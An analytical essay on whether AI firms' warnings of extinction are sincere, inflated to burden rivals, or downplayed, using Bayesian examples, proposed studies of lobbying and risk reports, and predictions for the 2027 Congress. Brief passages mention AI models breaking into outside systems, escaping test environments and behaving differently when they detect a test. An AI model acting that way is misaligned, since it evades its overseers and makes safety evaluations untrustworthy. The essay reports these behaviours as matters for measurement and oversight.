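|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Assumed chance of a public warning of extinction | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Probability after the warning | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| Assumed chance of supporting a rule that exempts small rivals and can block the firm's own release | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Probability after both | 32% | 4% | 64% |

The warning makes the downplaying account less likely and leaves the other two equally likely. Support for the rule then makes sincerity twice as likely as inflation, given the assumption in the table that a sincere firm is twice as likely to support such a rule as a firm that inflates the danger.

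A critic could reasonably reject that assumption. The exemption may spare only companies too small to threaten the leader, and a leader with a large safety team may expect to pass reviews that delay its closest competitors. If the critic raises the inflation figure from 0.3 to 0.6 for these reasons, inflation and sincerity tie again at 49 per cent each. The two sides would still disagree about the firm's motives, even though they agreed about everything it had done.

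More evidence can settle such a disagreement if it is independent. If inflation and sincerity are the only accounts considered, five independent observations that were each twice as likely under sincerity would raise the probability of sincerity from 50 to 97 per cent. Five essays by the same chief executive are not independent, since whatever led him to write the first probably led him to write the others.

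The example also leaves out the possibility that a leader both believes his warnings and wants a law that holds back his rivals. Suppose this mixed account joins the other three, and all four start at 25 per cent. Under the mixed account, the warning has a probability of 0.9 and support for the rule has a probability of 0.4. With the original figures for the others, the result is 22.5 per cent for pure inflation, 2.5 per cent for downplaying, 45 per cent for pure sincerity and 30 per cent for the mixture. The chance that the leader means what he says is 75 per cent, and the chance that the firm wants protection from competitors is 52.5 per cent. These add up to more than 100 per cent because both are true in the mixed case.

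Influence that serves a firm can also benefit the public. *Regulatory capture and quality* models an industry that can spend resources on two ways to win over a policymaker. One only shifts his preferences toward the industry, while the other also gives him information that makes the effects of policy less uncertain. Because the industry hopes to win him over, it may produce more information than it otherwise would, so making him immune to capture isn't always best for the public. Similarly, an AI company's expensive research on its own models' dangers could both inform a regulator and make him more sympathetic to the company.

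### Studies that researchers could run

Researchers could collect pairs of texts in which a company discusses the same subject in public and with officials, remove the names and dates, and have people who don't know the source rate them. The raters would record how serious the danger sounds, whether it is attributed to misuse or misalignment, and what the company asks the government to do. If companies exaggerate the danger, they should sound more alarmed in public than in private. If they downplay it, their requests should be weaker in private, especially about their own models. If they are sincere, the two sets of texts should differ little.

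Anthropic's 2026 proposals allow a rough comparison between what a company says publicly and what it proposes to lawmakers. In June, Amodei wrote that preemption should be "surgical" and leave states free to regulate matters outside the safety functions that a federal law covered. The draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress that autumn roughly matched this position. Critics objected that the bill would override state safety rules, but the June text had already accepted preemption of those safety functions.

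The two texts differ much more on who could stop a model. In June, Amodei wanted an agency that could block or reverse releases. According to Báo Gia Lai's *Anthropic đề xuất cơ chế đình chỉ các mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, the Commerce Department would have had to ask a court to stop a model under the draft, and no other federal agency or official could have suspended a model's development, deployment or internal use. The downplaying account predicts this kind of difference, but one pair of texts is weak evidence for it.

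The main difficulty would be getting enough pairs. TIME obtained OpenAI's 2022 paper through European freedom-of-information requests, but the US Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover Congress. Leaked texts are probably more embarrassing than those that stay private. Raters may also recognise Amodei's prose with his name removed, and any bill will sound calmer than a speech, so it is safer to compare the policies companies request than their tone.

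**Tone before and after a change in market position.** A firm that warns of AI's dangers to protect its lead should warn more when it is ahead and less when it falls behind. Researchers could rate several years of speeches and see whether a company's tone changes after it gains or loses the lead. They would compare that company with others whose position stayed the same over the same months, to allow for news that affects everyone.

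Anthropic's stock-market listing shows how hard it would be to isolate one cause. On 10 June 2026, while preparing to list, the company asked Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal replacement, according to CNA's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. It also called for independent tests of the most powerful models and did not answer Reuters' question about the timing. Eleven days after the November listing, Amodei asked for much more, including a power to block internal training. In between, several companies' models had broken into outside systems and Democrats had won Congress. Securities law also restricts what a company may say while it prepares to sell shares, which may have made the June requests more restrained.

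Amodei gave his own explanation in June, writing that a law passed before the risks were clear could have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He said Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois first, so that the evidence they produced could guide stricter laws. If he is right, the company's requests for regulation should follow new evidence of danger more closely than its market position. Researchers could also test this if someone outside the company established when the evidence appeared.

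A company's requests for changes to a bill are more specific than its endorsement of the whole bill. Researchers could record whether each request would add to the company's own duties, add to its rivals' duties or reduce everyone's. Most of Anthropic's requests on SB 1047 would have reduced everyone's duties.

Yackee and Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), which Carpenter cites, is a precedent from research on federal agencies. It compared the comments that businesses and others sent to agencies with the changes in the final rules. Agencies appeared to move toward what businesses asked for but not what others asked for. The study measured influence rather than motive, and a similar study of AI policy would have the same limitation unless it also recorded whom each request burdened.

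Lobbying requests can be hard to classify. Going by Keith's account, the trade-group head Matt Schruers would classify a request for preemption as help for small businesses, while a critic might classify it as relief for Google. Changes to a threshold are easier to classify. Broadband Breakfast reports that Utah's failed AI bill put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. A company that asked to lower that figure would plainly be trying to burden smaller rivals. Researchers would still miss anything lobbyists said in unrecorded conversations.

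A study could compare each risk rating in a company's report with an independent evaluator's finding on the same version of the model. Extinction risk has no agreed baseline, so the study would have to use things that testers can measure now, such as how often a model escapes a test environment or behaves differently when it detects a test. If companies downplay the dangers, their ratings should be too low more often than too high. The reverse should hold if they exaggerate, while honest mistakes should fall on both sides.

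Suppose 12 of a company's ratings disagreed with the outside findings, and ten of them were more reassuring than the findings. If each error were equally likely to go either way, at least ten would be too reassuring only about 2 per cent of the time. That would be good evidence of bias, though the bias could come from optimism rather than a wish to mislead. The calculation assumes the ratings are independent, which they wouldn't be if one faulty test produced several of them. A rating such as "low" is hard to score unless the company attaches a number to it. Outside evaluators depend on developers for access, so they may examine the most open companies' models most closely.

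### Documents that could show intent

Public behaviour can be evidence for one motive over another, but proving intent usually takes internal records. The most useful would be board papers on regulation, instructions to lobbyists, private risk estimates, and forecasts of what a proposed rule would cost competitors.

An internal memo would support the inflation account if it showed that staff thought the danger was well below the company's public estimate but recommended the higher figure because it would help win a rule against rivals. It would support the downplaying account if it showed that staff thought the danger was above the public estimate, or that they told lobbyists to keep misalignment out of a bill because the company's own models might fail the tests. Sincerity is harder to prove from documents, and the best evidence would be private estimates that match the public ones, together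 with instructions to accept a costly rule for safety reasons even if competitors gained from it.

Lawsuits could make some of these records public. California's suit against OpenAI concerns how the company contained its experimental systems, so internal risk estimates might come out. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news article, links to a report of another suit, which seeks to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing AI. Neither suit seems likely to reveal much about lobbying, because asking for a self-serving law is legal and the plaintiffs may have little reason to request documents about it. Companies can also withhold legal advice, and they often settle before a trial makes their files public.

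Congressional committees can ask about lobbying directly. Senator Ed Markey joked on election night about how many subpoenas Democrats would issue, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats and outside groups have also signalled that their oversight will cover how AI companies disclose safety incidents. But committees may favour embarrassing messages over representative ones, so researchers would need complete sets of files.

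An incriminating letter may not prove that an industry shaped its own regulation. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would increasingly take the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have repeatedly quoted this as proof that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss object that it shows only what one interested observer predicted. A similar email from an AI executive would show what he hoped for, but researchers would still have to find out whether his company acted on it and whether the law changed as a result.

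### Predictions for the Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto any AI legislation they pass, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

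The most likely test is a new version of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan will have to reintroduce because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. The 2026 bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Her new version would let stricter state laws stand, expand incident reporting, and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

If the inflation account is right, leading developers should support such a bill and try to extend it to more of their rivals. They might ask for a lower compute threshold, a licence for developers or limits on open-weight release. They should also have little objection to stricter state laws that burden those rivals.

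If the downplaying account is right, developers will praise the bill while working to weaken the parts that concern their own systems. They will seek a narrower definition of a reportable incident, oppose the audits of AI that builds AI, and ask Congress to override stricter state laws. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal one. A company could seek the same override quietly by accepting stricter state laws in principle and then lobbying for a test that few of them would pass.

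If the sincerity account is right, we would expect Anthropic to keep asking for a waiting period and a power to block internal training, even if it falls behind Google or its shareholders complain. We would also expect OpenAI to ask for binding limits on superintelligence after public alarm fades. Persisting may put Anthropic at some disadvantage, since *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have met a chilly reception outside the company.

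A company risks little by endorsing a bill that everyone expects the president to veto, so public support in 2027 will be weak evidence unless the bill has a real chance of becoming law. Companies' requests to change AI provisions in a defence bill would be better evidence, because Congress passes a defence bill every year and presidents rarely veto it. Their positions on state bills would also be better evidence, because the president can't veto those, although the White House helped stop the last version of Doug Fiefia's Utah proposal. Fiefia plans to bring it back in the coming session.

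The inflation account will have failed its clearest test if this Congress does serious work on an AI bill before it ends in January 2029 and no leading developer has tried to extend such a bill to cover smaller rivals. The downplaying account will have failed if the companies have accepted audits of their internal models and investigators with subpoenas have found no serious incidents that the companies hid.
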